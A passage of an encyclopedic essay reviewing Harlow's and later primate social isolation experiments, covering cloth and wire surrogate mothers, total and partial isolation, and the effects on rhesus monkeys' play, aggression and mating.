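# Primate social isolation experiments as evidence on rearing conditions and social behavior

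## The experiments, the animals and the question

In the primate social isolation experiments, psychologists raised infant monkeys without some or all of the company that young monkeys normally have, and observed their behavior. Harry Harlow, who worked at the University of Wisconsin from 1930 to 1974, began the best-known experiments in the late 1950s. Harlow and his colleagues took newborn rhesus macaques from their mothers and raised some with artificial mothers made of wire or cloth, some alone in wire cages, some in closed chambers where they met no other animal, and some only with other infants. Many of the monkeys raised without company grew up unable to play, mate or look after young normally, though contact with younger monkeys could partly reverse these effects.

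The work began when Harlow's laboratory set out to breed its own monkeys because imported ones were expensive and often diseased, according to *Harry Frederick Harlow*, Sidowski and Lindsley's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. The staff separated forty infants from their mothers and raised them in separate cages. These monkeys were free of disease, but they behaved bizarrely and failed to breed as adults. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) reported that more than 60 infants separated 6 to 12 hours after birth were healthier and heavier than infants raised by their own mothers. Poor nutrition or medical care therefore doesn't explain the monkeys' abnormal behavior.

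People still cite the experiments when they discuss what infants need. When a macaque named Punch, abandoned by his mother at a Japanese zoo, became famous for clinging to a toy orangutan, Nielsen (2026) used Harlow's work to explain the attachment in *A viral monkey, his plushie, and a 70-year-old experiment*. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Harlow's Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact*, credits the studies with groundbreaking evidence for the importance of a mother's touch. People also still cite the experiments because nobody is likely to repeat them. In *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a review of sixty years of such work, Zhang (2017) judges that ethics rules would most likely forbid the extreme versions today. Writers have also used the experiments in arguments about how children, and lately AI systems,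 come to have good values.

### How rhesus monkeys normally grow up

A wild or free-ranging rhesus infant spends its first days clinging to its mother's belly. For *Behavior of Infant Rhesus Monkeys and Their Mothers in a Free-ranging Band*, Kaufmann (1966) watched the largest band on Cayo Santiago, an islet off Puerto Rico, through a birth season that produced 30 infants there. Kaufmann followed two mothers closely. In the first month, the experienced one was out of contact with her infant for 3.5 percent of the observed time and the first-time mother for 0.7 percent. Some infants could walk several feet by the end of the first week, but almost every mother at first forcibly held her infant back from other monkeys. Most mothers stopped restricting their infants in the seventh or eighth week.

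The infants Kaufmann observed began to play at three to four weeks, climbing and crawling near each other with little contact. By the sixth or seventh week they were wrestling, chasing and giving inhibited bites. In Harlow's laboratory, normal infants were only beginning to play at about three months, and play dominated their social life by nine months. Kaufmann had warned that the restricted company in laboratories might change the rate of development. The difference affects how the isolation studies are interpreted, because a monkey isolated for its first three months has missed almost no play on Harlow's timetable but about two months of it on Kaufmann's.

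Playing with age-mates is a young monkey's main social activity from about six months until puberty, according to Zhang. The most detailed recent record is *Delineating connectivity and quality of peer–peer pre-pubescent rhesus macaque (Macaca mulatta) relationships* (Pritchard, Bonnell and colleagues, 2025), which followed 49 monkeys for their first three years in an outdoor group of about 130 in California. The rate of play within each pair rose until about month 10 and then fell until about month 24, while aggression within pairs kept rising with age. The young received more grooming than they gave for the first ten months, but by around month 20 they typically gave more than they received.

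Harlow put a lot of weight on this order of events. In his account, infants love first their mother and then their age-mates, aggression matures later, and the earlier affection softens it toward members of the group. Infants are slow to understand aggression in others. On Cayo Santiago, Kaufmann saw them ignore the stares and even the blows of adult males. The one exception was a 58-day-old that crouched and gave a slight submissive grin after a male hit it a second time, harder.

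Rhesus monkeys reach sexual maturity between the ages of three and four. They live in crowded groups. NC3Rs' *rhesus macaque*, a reference page from the British centre for reducing and refining animal research, describes these groups as built around mothers, daughters and sisters, with firm rank orders in both sexes and grooming to hold the group together. Females stay in the group they were born in, while most males leave before they mature.

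Harlow applied his results to children using the rule of thumb that monkeys grow up four or five times faster. He likened three months of total isolation to one year in an inadequate orphanage, six months to two years, and twelve months to four years. These equivalents were Harlow's analogy, and no one established them by raising children in matching conditions. They were also inconsistent with another comparison his group made. According to the University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments*, the group equated 90 days of deprivation in a monkey with six months in a human, a factor of two instead of four.

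A single multiplier probably can't convert macaque age to human age. Vijayan and De Paris (2024), in *Nonhuman primate models of pediatric viral diseases*, found no clear guidelines for the conversion. They cite one estimate that macaques age four times faster than humans, based on behavioral milestones, and another of about three times, based on the diseases of aging. Multiplying by four works fairly well at puberty, where three to four years becomes twelve to sixteen. It works badly in early infancy, when the isolation took place. Four times two weeks is only eight weeks, but Vijayan and De Paris, whose own age groups are based on immune development, place a two-week-old macaque closer to a human toddler than to a baby.

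### The rearing conditions

Researchers have raised monkeys apart from their mothers in many ways. In total social isolation, the infant lives in a closed chamber where it cannot see or touch other monkeys. An animal raised this way is called an isolate. In partial social isolation, the infant lives alone in a wire cage and can see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. A surrogate mother is an inanimate object, covered in wire or cloth, that replaces the real mother. In cross-fostering, an unrelated mother raises a newborn so that researchers can separate the effects of rearing from those of inheritance.

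| Rearing condition | Mother | Age-mates | Touch of other monkeys | Sight of other monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother-reared in a group | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Cross-fostered in a group | Replaced by an unrelated female | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Peer-reared | Removed | Kept | Kept, with age-mates only | Kept |
| Surrogate-peer-reared | Replaced by an object | Limited, often to two hours a day | Limited to play sessions | Kept at least during play sessions |
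| Surrogate-reared | Replaced by an object | Removed | Removed | Usually kept |
| Partial social isolation | Removed | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Total social isolation | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

"Nursery-reared" is a looser term for monkeys raised by human staff, with or without age-mates, and it overlaps with several rows. *Infant rhesus macaque (Macaca mulatta) personality and subjective well-being* describes a nursery at the US National Institutes of Health where infants lived singly for about five weeks before joining small groups. They were much less isolated than monkeys in a closed chamber, since they could see and hear each other and people were present for 13 hours a day, handling feeding and cleaning every two hours.

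Peer-reared monkeys usually start in a nursery. At NICHD, the US child health institute where much of the later work took place, staff hand-reared these infants for a month, then kept them in small groups of age-mates for six more months. At seven to eight months, the mother-reared, peer-reared and surrogate-peer-reared monkeys all moved into one large pen, where they stayed until puberty. This design is useful because any difference that persists once the animals live together must come from their first months (or from something that differed between the groups before birth).

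The table also shows why the most famous comparison, between isolates and mother-reared monkeys, is the least informative. The two differ in every column, and a closed chamber also removes sounds, smells and most of the things an infant could explore. If the isolate turns out badly, any of these losses could be responsible. Comparing peer-reared with mother-reared monkeys comes closer to testing the effect of the mother alone, although the peer-reared infant has also lost contact with all other adults. By 1962 Harlow and his wife Margaret, a child psychologist, thought the distinction between mothers and age-mates was important. The summary of their Scientific American article, *Social Deprivation in Monkeys*, suggested that relations with peers might be even more decisive than maternal care.

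Researchers later also used milder methods. They separated infants from their mothers for a few days, or kept the pair together but made finding food difficult or unpredictable for the mother, which stresses her and changes how she treats her infant.

### The theory Harlow opposed

In the 1950s most psychologists thought that an infant learns to love its mother because she feeds it. The theory starts from a few primary drives, chiefly hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex. When an infant is hungry, its mother relieves the discomfort with milk. After enough repetitions, the sight and feel of the mother become rewarding because they signal relief. Psychologists called her a secondary reinforcer and the resulting love a derived drive. On this view the mother matters only because she is associated with relief, and an infant would come to love anything that fed it reliably.

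Harlow thought the theory conflicted with what was already known. In the laboratory, derived drives fade fairly quickly once the signal stops predicting food (a process called extinction). But human affection lasts for life, long after the mother stops feeding the child, and it spreads to other people. This objection is reasonable, but I don't think it is decisive by itself. A defender of the theory could reply that habits that pay off only some of the time are known to fade slowly, and that a mother relieves many discomforts besides hunger.

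Harlow also had evidence from his own laboratory that the list of primary drives was too short. Sidowski and Lindsley describe monkeys that worked incessantly at mechanical puzzles without a food reward, apparently out of curiosity.

Infant monkeys raised in bare cages clung to the folded gauze diapers on the floor and threw tantrums when the staff took them away for cleaning. A one-day-old infant also responded to the cloth. Harlow proposed that softness satisfies a need of its own, which he called contact comfort. He built artificial mothers to separate the effect of softness from that of feeding, and the infants preferred the cloth mother whether or not it gave milk.

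### What the evidence has to settle

The claim at issue is that good values form only with social scaffolding, meaning care, play, correction and example from others during development. People who cite the monkeys for it tend to run together three claims:

- An infant needs social contact to develop normal social behavior.
- An infant needs social contact to care about others at all.
- Social contact supplies the content of what an individual cares about.

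Whether monkeys need company to develop normal social behavior and whether they care about company are questions that need different evidence. To answer the first, researchers only need to raise monkeys alone and then watch them among others. The second is harder to test, because a monkey that wants company but doesn't know how to behave in it can look much like one that doesn't want it.

Isolation experiments alone can't show why monkeys come to care about particular things. If a monkey raised alone turns out indifferent to others, company was necessary for it to care about them, but the experiment doesn't show what company contributes. To find that out, researchers have to raise infants with different kinds of company and see whether they come to care about different things. The closest most of this research comes to such a test is cross-fostering.

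The underlying distinction is between enabling experience, which lets an existing disposition develop, and instructive experience, which determines what disposition develops. Learning to talk involves both. A child has to hear some language, whether Korean or Finnish, to speak at all, and the language it hears determines which one it speaks.

In the theory that Harlow opposed, feeding teaches an infant what to love. If infants are instead born ready to love soft, warm things they can cling to, contact may only enable an attachment whose general form already exists. Many kinds of company, including rather poor ones, should be enough if company only enables an infant to care about others. But if company teaches the infant what to value, bad examples should produce bad values, and it matters a great deal who raises the infant.

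Monkeys can't tell us what they value, so a reasonable behavioral definition is that a monkey values what it approaches, protects or works for when it has a choice. Harlow's laboratory had ways to measure this. In one test, adapted from work by the psychologist Robert Butler, an infant in a box could repeatedly open a door, with a look outside as the only reward, and the experimenters counted how often it did so for different sights. In another, the infant had to undo a three-part mechanical puzzle to enter a compartment that held its surrogate mother on half the trials and was empty on the other half. If the infant worked harder at the puzzle when the mother was inside, that would be evidence that it valued her, not just that it had the skill to undo the puzzle.

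Fear makes curiosity hard to measure. An infant that crouches in a strange room and ignores the toys may have no interest in them, or may be too frightened to explore. Harlow could tell these apart by putting the cloth mother in the room. Infants raised with her then explored, returning to her between trips, which showed that they had been curious but too afraid to act on it.

Working to reach a cloth mother shows that an infant wants comfort, but it is little evidence that the infant cares about another animal. Better evidence would be a monkey doing something for another's benefit. Kaufmann saw older siblings pick up infants that had been left behind and carry them to their mothers, and twice saw adult females try to fetch other females' infants down from trees while the infants' own mothers ignored them. These acts have other possible explanations, such as a simple attraction to infants,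 but a claim about caring has to be about behavior of this kind.

Much of what researchers recorded in isolates concerns something other than values. The primatologist William Mason sorted their abnormalities into four categories, which Zhang reproduces: abnormal postures and movements, such as rocking; disturbances of motivation, such as excessive fear or arousal; poorly coordinated actions, such as inadequate sexual behavior; and failures of communication, such as not withdrawing from an aggressor's threat. Rocking belongs with the self-clasping, huddling and self-biting that researchers call self-directed behavior, and it isn't obviously a matter of values. Poor coordination and missed threats look like missing skills. Only the motivational disturbances come close to involving values, and the examples given are fear and arousal, not indifference to other monkeys.

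## Infant monkeys choosing between artificial mothers

Harlow tested whether infants come to love whatever feeds them by giving each of eight newborn rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers and recording where it spent its time. The cloth mother was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and tan terry cloth. The wire mother was a bare mesh form that could support a nursing infant just as well. Both were warm, and each stood in its own cubicle next to the infant's cage. Four infants got milk from a bottle in the cloth mother's chest, and the other four got it from the wire mother. Most could feed themselves this way within two or three days.

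Automatic recorders timed the infants' contact with each mother for 165 days, and both groups spent most of the day on the cloth one. Harlow later gave four older monkeys the same pair of mothers. They spent about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, roughly half as long as the original eight, so the original figure was near 18 hours. In 1960 footage that Comer presents in *"Wire Mothers" and Attachment*, Harlow says one infant, number 106, spent 17 to 18 hours a day on the cloth mother. This infant fed from the wire mother but spent less than an hour a day on it. Years later Harlow wrote that infants clung to their cloth mothers for 23 hours a day, but the earlier figures are closer to the records and easier to believe.

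Infants that fed from the wire mother responded to it less as they grew older and to the cloth mother more. According to *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), Harlow's account for Scientific American, they stayed on the wire mother no longer than feeding required. If feeding created the attachment, the wire mother should have become slightly more attractive to them with each meal.

Among the infants that fed from the wire mother, the preference for cloth grew over time. This is evidence against the feeding theory, even if the infants had connected cloth with milk before the experiment was properly under way. They might have made that connection in their first days, because staff gave them extra milk until they could manage the bottle, and a gauze diaper covered the heating pad on the cage floor for two weeks. But the connection should have weakened once all their milk came from bare wire.

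Harlow and Zimmermann (1959), in *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, found evidence that feeding probably made the attachment appear sooner and made it stronger at first, but they concluded that feeding was neither necessary nor sufficient for affection to develop. Infants with only a wire mother drank as much milk and gained as much weight as infants with only a cloth one, though their stools were softer, which Harlow thought might be a sign of stress.

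### Comfort in frightening places

Hours of contact are an imperfect measure of attachment, because an infant may just be sitting where it is comfortable. Some infants that Harlow raised with both a cloth mother and a padded crib spent more time on the crib, probably because the cloth mother was too steep to sleep on. In a strange room, though, the same infants clearly preferred the mother. Tests that frightened the infants are therefore better evidence of attachment than the contact records.

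In the fear test, Harlow showed the infants frightening objects, such as a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum, while both mothers were within reach. In the early tests an infant sometimes ran to the wire mother but soon moved to the cloth one. After rubbing against the cloth, it would turn and look at the bear, and some infants then walked up to it. The infants' preference for the cloth mother grew with age and didn't depend on which mother had fed them.

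The open-field test took place in a room six feet long, wide and high that contained unfamiliar objects such as a doorknob and a crumpled piece of paper. Four of the eight infants went in for three minutes at a time, twice a week for eight weeks, with the cloth mother present in every other session. Observers combined crying, crouching, rocking and sucking into an emotionality score. The cloth mother's presence cut the score in half. Harlow's 1959 article reports a larger effect, with scores nearly tripling when she was absent. With so few infants, the exact size of the difference is unreliable, but scores were lower with the cloth mother present in both accounts.

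A folded cloth diaper lay in the room during every session. Infants without their mother often clutched it, but it never calmed them. Softness alone, at least that of an ordinary diaper, was therefore not enough to reassure an infant. But cloth could reassure infants that had become attached to it. Candland and Mason (1968), in *Infant Monkey Heart Rate*, studied four infants, two geladas and two macaques of other species, that had grown up alone with a terry-cloth towel always in the cage. These infants clung to the towel, worked to get it back and became calmer when they had it.

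Harlow's control groups support the same interpretation. Four infants that had grown up without an artificial mother were as upset in the empty room as the others. The cloth mother did not comfort them, and their distress scores were slightly higher when it was there. Harlow suspected that its face frightened monkeys that had not got used to it in their first 40 to 60 days.

Harlow also gave the infants a door-opening test. On successive days, they could look out of a viewing box at the cloth mother, the wire mother, another infant monkey or an empty box.

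| Artificial mothers in the cage | Behavior in the strange room | Behavior in the viewing box |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth and wire | Much calmer with the cloth mother present | Looked at the cloth mother about as often as at another infant, and at the wire mother no more than at an empty box |
| Cloth only | Much calmer with the cloth mother present | Same pattern |
| Wire only | Very frightened with or without the wire mother | Looked at another infant more than at either mother, and at an empty box more than at the wire mother |
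| None | Slightly more frightened with the cloth mother present | Looked at the two mothers equally, and at another infant more |

Infants raised with only a wire mother were the most frightened. They ran to a wall or corner, clasped their heads and bodies and rocked. The 2026 review *Attachment Theory* describes them as having developed an avoidant attachment to the wire mother. "Avoidant" may be fair, since they looked at it less than at an empty box, but it is more doubtful that they were attached to it. Harlow and Zimmermann thought that infants form only a weak attachment, if any, without contact comfort, and nothing these infants did in the tests suggests that they wanted the wire mother.

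The bottom row of the table bears on whether monkeys need company to be interested in each other. The infants without an artificial mother had never touched another monkey, yet they wanted to look at a monkey more than at either of the objects. They were not completely inexperienced, because they had been able to see and hear monkeys in the neighboring cages, and wanting to look at another monkey does not show that they cared about it. Still, their interest in other monkeys had developed without touch or play.

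### Separation, and infants that got a mother late

When the first four infants were about five and a half months old, Harlow took their artificial mothers away and tested the infants for another six months. The door-opening tests showed no real decline in their interest in the cloth mother. In the strange room, they had earlier used the cloth mother as a base for exploring, but now they ran to it, clung to it and rarely left. Occasionally one would dash off, grab the piece of paper and bring it straight back.

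The puzzle test gave the most direct evidence of what the infants wanted. Before the separation, they worked at the locks just as much when the compartment behind the door was empty as when it held the cloth mother. Afterward, they worked much harder when the mother was there. They had little reason to work for the cloth mother earlier, when they could have it at home at any hour, and monkeys will work at a puzzle for its own sake. A test of what an animal values may therefore show nothing while the animal still has free access to it.

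Harlow also put the cloth mother in the strange room under a clear plastic box, so the infants could see it but not touch it. They were frustrated at first, and some crashed into the plastic several times. They soon began to use the box as a base, playing nearby and carrying objects to it. By this stage, seeing the mother reassured them even without contact, and they were only slightly more upset than when they could touch the cloth.

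Infants raised from birth with a cloth mother had lost little or none of their responsiveness to it even after 18 months apart. This is hard to explain with the feeding theory, though the few minutes of contact in many of the tests might have maintained a learned habit. But infants raised only with a wire mother that fed them were also reunited with it occasionally, and Harlow and Zimmermann found no consistent response to the wire mother, apart from a gradual calming that repeated testing could explain.

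The four infants without artificial mothers got a cloth one and a wire one when they were 250 days old. They screamed, tried to escape whenever the cage door opened and kept as far from both objects as they could. The fear lasted only 12 to 48 hours, and within ten days they were spending nine hours a day on the cloth mother, contrary to Harlow's first thought that they were too old to become attached to a mother. About two months later, the cloth mother's presence also halved their emotionality scores, although they approached it indirectly and didn't rush to clutch it.

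Harlow's two accounts disagree about how well these monkeys did after getting mothers late. In 1958 he called the calming effect strikingly similar to that in infants with a cloth mother from birth. In 1959 he wrote that they got far less reassurance, lost their attachment rapidly after separation and were incapable of forming a lasting tie. Four monkeys are too few to support that last claim. As Harlow had pointed out in 1958, they were about three months older when they got their mothers than the other infants had been when they lost theirs, and older monkeys may cling less in any case. They may also have lived with the cloth mothers for a shorter time before losing them. The results suggest that attachment forms more readily during a sensitive period, and they are evidence against the ability to form it ending in the first eight months.

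### How little it took to make a mother

Later experiments varied one feature of the artificial mother at a time. Furchner and Harlow, in *Preference for various surrogate surfaces among infant rhesus monkeys*, offered two infants a choice of four coverings. The infants spent the most time on cotton sock, followed by rayon and vinyl, which tied, and then sandpaper. Infants given a choice between a stationary cloth mother and a rocking one preferred the rocking one, though the strength of this preference varied from day to day. Harlow and Zimmermann compared a cloth mother with a flat slope covered in the same cloth, and their preliminary results with four infants suggested that having something to cling to added to the appeal of softness.

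The evidence on warmth is mixed. In 1959 Harlow reported that heating a cloth mother didn't seem to make it more attractive, and that infants readily left a heating pad for an unheated mother. But his laboratory was always comfortably warm, and he noted that the result might differ in a cold room. Harlow and Suomi (1970), in *Nature of love*, returned to temperature along with milk, faces, surfaces and motion. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes a lesser-known comparison of two infants. One had grown up with a warm mother, and it became less affectionate and explored much less when Harlow's group replaced that mother with a cold one. It recovered when the warm mother returned. The other infant started with a cold mother and never became as affectionate as the first. With only two animals, the comparison can only suggest that early warmth has a lasting effect.

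The best evidence about how infants learn what their mother is came by accident from the first infant in the program. It was born a month early, before anyone had designed a face for the cloth mother, and lived for 180 days with one whose head was a plain wooden ball. Harlow then gave it two cloth mothers with painted faces. The infant turned both heads around to show their smooth backs, and did so again every time the experimenter turned them to the front. Eventually it took the heads off and rolled them into its cage. It showed no sign of fear. The infant preferred the faceless mother it knew, even though a painted face was presumably more like a monkey's than a wooden ball was.

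These infants formed a strong preference without a living partner, and some preferred an object that never fed them. They appear to have been born ready to attach themselves to something soft they could hold. Which object they became attached to depended on what was in the cage, whether a cloth figure, a figure with no face or a towel, so experience seems to have both allowed the attachment to form and shaped what it was to. But bare wire produced little or no attachment, even when it came with milk.

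### Mothers that hurt

Harlow's group later tried to make infants emotionally disturbed by giving them cloth mothers that could be made to attack them. One blasted the infant with compressed air. Another shook so violently that the infant's head and teeth rattled. A third contained a wire frame that sprang forward and threw the infant off, and a fourth pushed sharp brass spikes out through its front on command.

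The infants clung tighter to the artificial mothers when the air blasts or shaking started. Those thrown to the floor waited for the frame to go back in, then climbed on again. The spikes distressed the infants, but they returned as soon as the spikes retracted. The researchers had wanted to produce lasting psychological disturbance and considered the project a failure.

Harlow's explanation was that a frightened infant clings to its mother whatever she does, so a mother that causes the fear also makes the infant need her more. A simple theory of reward and punishment predicts that the infants would learn to stay away. Their attachment evidently withstood punishment, but its strength is difficult to judge because Harlow gave no numbers of infants or minutes of contact. The infants also had little choice, since their only soft object was the one that sometimes hurt them. A fairer test would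 have put a harmless cloth mother in the next cubicle.

The results suggest that an infant's devotion to its mother is poor evidence of good care. An infant may cling hard because it loves its mother, because it is frightened, or both, and anyone who measured only contact time would have rated the abusive mothers highly.

### What a cloth mother couldn't provide

In 1958 Harlow wrote that infants loved a cloth mother as much as a real one and got as much security from it. He based this on only two infants that had grown up with their own mothers, and he promised a proper test for the following year. The comparison covered only what infants do with a mother, such as clinging to her and running to her when frightened. A monkey also has to live with other monkeys, and a cloth figure can't play, threaten, groom or push an infant away.

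Monkeys that had lived with a cloth mother and no playmates still rocked and clasped themselves as they grew up, and as adults they were socially abnormal and mostly failed to mate. Harlow nevertheless later described the cloth mother as a way of raising nearly normal monkeys in partial isolation. That description is reasonable if normal means being able to calm down and explore a strange room, but not if it includes social behavior. The contrast is strong evidence that an infant can be securely attached to something and still not know how to behave with its own species.

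William Mason and Gershon Berkson raised newborn rhesus monkeys with artificial mothers that were alike except that some moved irregularly around the cage and others stayed still. Most of the infants with stationary mothers developed habitual rocking, but none of those with moving mothers did. A real mother carries her infant around all day, so rocking may be a way for the infant to supply movement that it would otherwise get from her. If so, rocking is not evidence that a monkey lacks love or social feeling, since an inanimate moving object could prevent it.

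Mason and M. D. Kenney then tried a living substitute, housing young rhesus monkeys with dogs. The monkeys were already attached to their mothers, age-mates or cloth mothers, and they formed new attachments to the dogs. An early attachment therefore didn't prevent a later one to a very different object, even an animal of another species.

Unlike a cloth mother, a dog also reacts to what a monkey does. *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys* (Wood, Mason and Kenney, 1979) compared monkeys raised with dogs and monkeys raised with inanimate mothers. When shown color slides between 18 and 30 months of age, the dog-raised monkeys looked more often and for longer, and they responded much more to novelty and complexity. Both groups lived in outdoor cages with plenty to look at, so dull surroundings can't explain the difference.

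The most likely reason is that a monkey living with a dog learns that its actions have effects and that its surroundings are worth watching. But dogs also differ from cloth figures in smell, warmth, movement and many other ways, and the slide experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. The experiments also measured curiosity, not social skill. A monkey could learn from a dog that companions respond to it, but not what a rhesus threat looks like or how hard it may bite in play.

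An infant monkey needs other monkeys to develop normal social behavior, but they don't have to include a mother. When Harlow's group wanted socially normal young monkeys to house with monkeys reared in isolation, it raised them with artificial mothers and gave them playmates.

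## Total isolation from birth and how its length and timing mattered

Harlow's group raised some infant monkeys with a cloth mother, which gave comfort but no company, and others with neither comfort nor company. In *Total social isolation in monkeys*, Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow (1965) reported on rhesus infants that spent their first 3, 6 or 12 months alone in closed chambers and then met monkeys of their own age. The researchers wanted to understand children who grow up in orphanages, poor foster homes and broken families, where too many things vary at once to identify a cause.

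Each infant went into a stainless-steel chamber a few hours after birth and met no animal or person until it came out. Knowt's *Total Social Isolation in Monkeys Study Notes*, a student summary of the paper, lists constant light, some opportunity to move and explore, and 70 decibels of white noise to mask outside sounds. Loud noises in the corridor still made the infants freeze or pay attention. This light and sound make it less likely that their eyes or ears simply deteriorated from disuse. But the infants also lacked changing scenery and anything that responded to what they did.

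The fullest account of this work and its follow-ups is *Maternal Deprivation Experiments in Psychology* (Stephens, 1986). Stephens was a critic writing for three anti-vivisection societies, but he summarizes the original papers one by one and quotes them at length. He describes a pilot study that the Harlows reported in 1962, in which eight infants spent three months in isolation and seven showed no noticeable effect. Infants isolated for two years were, in Harlow's words, "totally destroyed."

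### Three months, six months and a year

When the chambers opened, the infants went into what the researchers called emotional shock. The three-month isolates reacted worst. One of the six refused to eat and died, and a second would have starved if the staff had not force-fed it. Harlow later wrote that the survivors became normal within a month and played effectively with ordinary three-month-olds.

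The harm from six months of isolation lasted. When Harlow put these monkeys in a playroom with normally raised monkeys of the same age, the isolates showed very little contact play, such as wrestling. They improved slightly over a long period, but directed their social behavior at other six-month isolates and not at the normal monkeys. This selectivity suggests that they had some interest in company. The normal monkeys were presumably rougher and more skilled, and the isolates may have been too frightened to join them.

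After a year in the chamber, the isolates did not engage even in activity play, a very simple kind of play that Harlow used as a basic measure of adjustment. His group stopped testing them with normal monkeys after ten weeks because the normal monkeys were mauling the isolates, which could not have survived many more attacks.

| Time in the chamber | Reaction on release | Behavior with age-mates |
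|---|---|---|
| Birth to 3 months | Severe withdrawal, one death | Normal play within about a month |
| Birth to 6 months | Emotional shock | Very little contact play, slight improvement over time |
| Birth to 12 months | Emotional shock | No play; test stopped at 10 weeks |
| 6 to 12 months | Milder than in the three-month isolates | Much less lasting damage than after isolation from birth for 6 or 12 months |

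Some of the difference between the three-month and twelve-month isolates could be due to the age of the monkeys they met afterward rather than the length of their isolation. The three-month isolates joined infants that were only beginning to play, while the twelve-month isolates joined yearlings that could fight. Harlow attributed the yearlings' attacks to their age, since normal monkeys had developed aggression by then and the isolates had no defense against it.

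The monkeys isolated from 6 to 12 months of age also came out as yearlings, yet they were not socially ruined, so meeting yearlings was evidently not enough to cause the damage. Timing mattered as well as length, since the monkeys isolated for their first six months spent just as long in the chamber and did much worse.

The effect of timing is harder to explain. The first six months may be a sensitive period for social development, or earlier experience may have protected the late isolates regardless of their age. No late-isolation group can separate these explanations, because every monkey that reaches six months old has had six months of some kind of experience.

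Younger companions later helped even twelve-month isolates to recover, so social development does not have a critical period in the strict sense, in which the missing experience is useless if it comes too late. The evidence fits a sensitive period better. Textbook accounts often make a stronger claim. McGill University's *History Module*, a teaching page, describes later isolation of similar length as having practically no effect, and concludes that Harlow proved beyond any doubt that social development has a critical period.

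Monkeys first isolated as adults are affected far less. *Recognising depression in non-human primates*, a 2025 review of reported signs of depression, describes an experiment on 24 macaques from large outdoor groups. For eight days, twelve lived indoors alone and twelve lived indoors with a friendly partner. After two weeks back in their groups, the monkeys repeated the procedure. The solitary monkeys slept less than the paired ones the first time, and hunched more and moved less the second time. None of them met the review's criteria for depression.

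In 1971, Suomi and colleagues compared two groups of monkeys. The first had grown up in partial isolation and were still withdrawn and hurting themselves. The controls were born in India, had entered the laboratory before their second birthday, and had lived alone for 9 to 15 years. Both groups had therefore spent years alone in cages, but they differed in their early lives.

### Adolescence

Mitchell and colleagues (1966) tested eight of the isolates again when they were between 28 and 44 months old, about when rhesus monkeys mature. Each isolate had brief meetings with 12 strangers: four adults, four age-mates and four juveniles. Compared with eight socially experienced controls, the isolates were more fearful and more aggressive. They played less, showed less sexual behavior and made bizarre ritual movements.

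Their aggression was also misdirected. Some isolates attacked huge adult males that could easily have killed them, and some beat juveniles. McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975), in *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates*, add that a grown isolate will readily attack a newborn, which a normal monkey rarely does. Attacking an adult male looks like a failure to judge danger, but attacking an infant is closer to what people mean by bad values, because a normal monkey could also hurt an infant with little risk and usually doesn't. Still, a monkey that has never met an infant may attack because it is frightened or doesn't recognize the animal as an infant.

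The isolates' attacks are roughly what Harlow's theory of affection and aggression predicts, since their aggression had developed without earlier affection to soften it. But the simplest version of the theory wrongly predicts that the twelve-month isolates would be the most violent. The six-month isolates attacked, while the twelve-month isolates threatened many attacks but did not carry them out, probably because they were afraid. When Mitchell retested the monkeys at 42 to 54 months, they had improved in some ways, but hostility was increasingly replacing their fear.

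These tests were short meetings with strangers, so they measured how an isolate reacts to an unfamiliar monkey. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat a companion it had lived with for months.

In 1967, Sackett found a similar gradient among four-year-old monkeys raised in several different conditions. The more deprived a monkey's upbringing, the more fearful, withdrawn and inactive it was. In a later study of exploration in unfamiliar places, female isolates behaved more normally than male isolates.

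### Monkeys that could see others but not touch them

Partial isolation began as the laboratory's ordinary way of housing monkeys, and its effects surprised the researchers. By the early 1960s, the laboratory had 56 infants raised in wire cages to study. Many stared blankly, circled their cages or bit themselves. The biting usually didn't break the skin, but under stress some monkeys tore their limbs so badly that the laboratory had to kill them. Harlow also described monkeys whose arm would slowly rise as though it belonged to another animal, and who jumped in fright when they saw it.

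According to Harlow, his group did not recognize how disturbed these animals were until the British psychiatrist John Bowlby visited the laboratory. The researchers were lamenting their failure to produce mental illness in infant monkeys with artificial mothers that attacked them. Bowlby asked why they were trying, when their wire cages already held more disturbed monkeys than anyone had ever seen.

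Harlow thought that aggression matures whether or not a monkey has anyone to attack, and that a caged monkey turns it on itself. This would explain why self-biting appears late, but boredom, frustration or a lack of movement building up over years in a bare cage could also explain it. Researchers at the primate center in Davis, California, observed a group of these monkeys at 12 to 13 years of age and found that their abnormal behavior had persisted.

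William Mason made the first systematic comparison of socially restricted and wild-born monkeys, in papers that began to appear in 1960. The restricted monkeys had lived in partial isolation for their first 28 or 29 months. The wild-born monkeys were from India and came to the laboratory by way of a zoo. The restricted monkeys responded poorly to social signals and were worse at grooming, mating and handling aggression. Strange situations also upset them more. Mason concluded that orderly social relations depend on earlier social experience.

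The restricted monkeys had seen and heard other monkeys for more than two years, so observation alone had not taught them how to behave with them. The wild-born monkeys are an imperfect control because they had also experienced forests, weather, predators, capture and a long journey, any of which might have made an unfamiliar laboratory room less alarming. Those experiences could more easily explain the differences in fear than the differences in grooming and mating.

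### Failed mating

To try to get its monkeys to breed, Harlow's group put 15 of the oldest males and 15 of the oldest females, all separated from their mothers at birth, on an island at the Madison zoo for a summer. The staff saw no normal adult mating, only what Harlow called "ill-directed and infantile efforts."

According to Stephens, the Harlows reported that the monkeys on the island fought severely at first. Two injured females had to go back to the laboratory, and one male drowned. Some friendships formed, but sexual behavior did not recover, and the friendly contact stopped once the monkeys returned to their old quarters.

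A male that tries to mount and gets the position wrong has a sexual motive but lacks the skill to act on it. The friendships suggest that at least some adults that had grown up alone would also seek company when they had the chance. Both observations come from partial isolates, though, and monkeys from the closed chambers may have lost more.

Harlow's group eventually got about half of the isolated females pregnant, often by tying them down in a device he named the "rape rack." These pregnancies let the researchers study how the females treated their infants, but they are not evidence that the females' sexual behavior had recovered.

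Other laboratories got mixed results. Meier, working for the US Public Health Service, reported in 1965 that partial isolation had little or no effect on adult reproduction, but Missakian found clear impairment in 1969. Mating failure was common after partial isolation but perhaps not inevitable, and unidentified details of housing or testing may have determined the outcome.

### Learning was mostly unharmed

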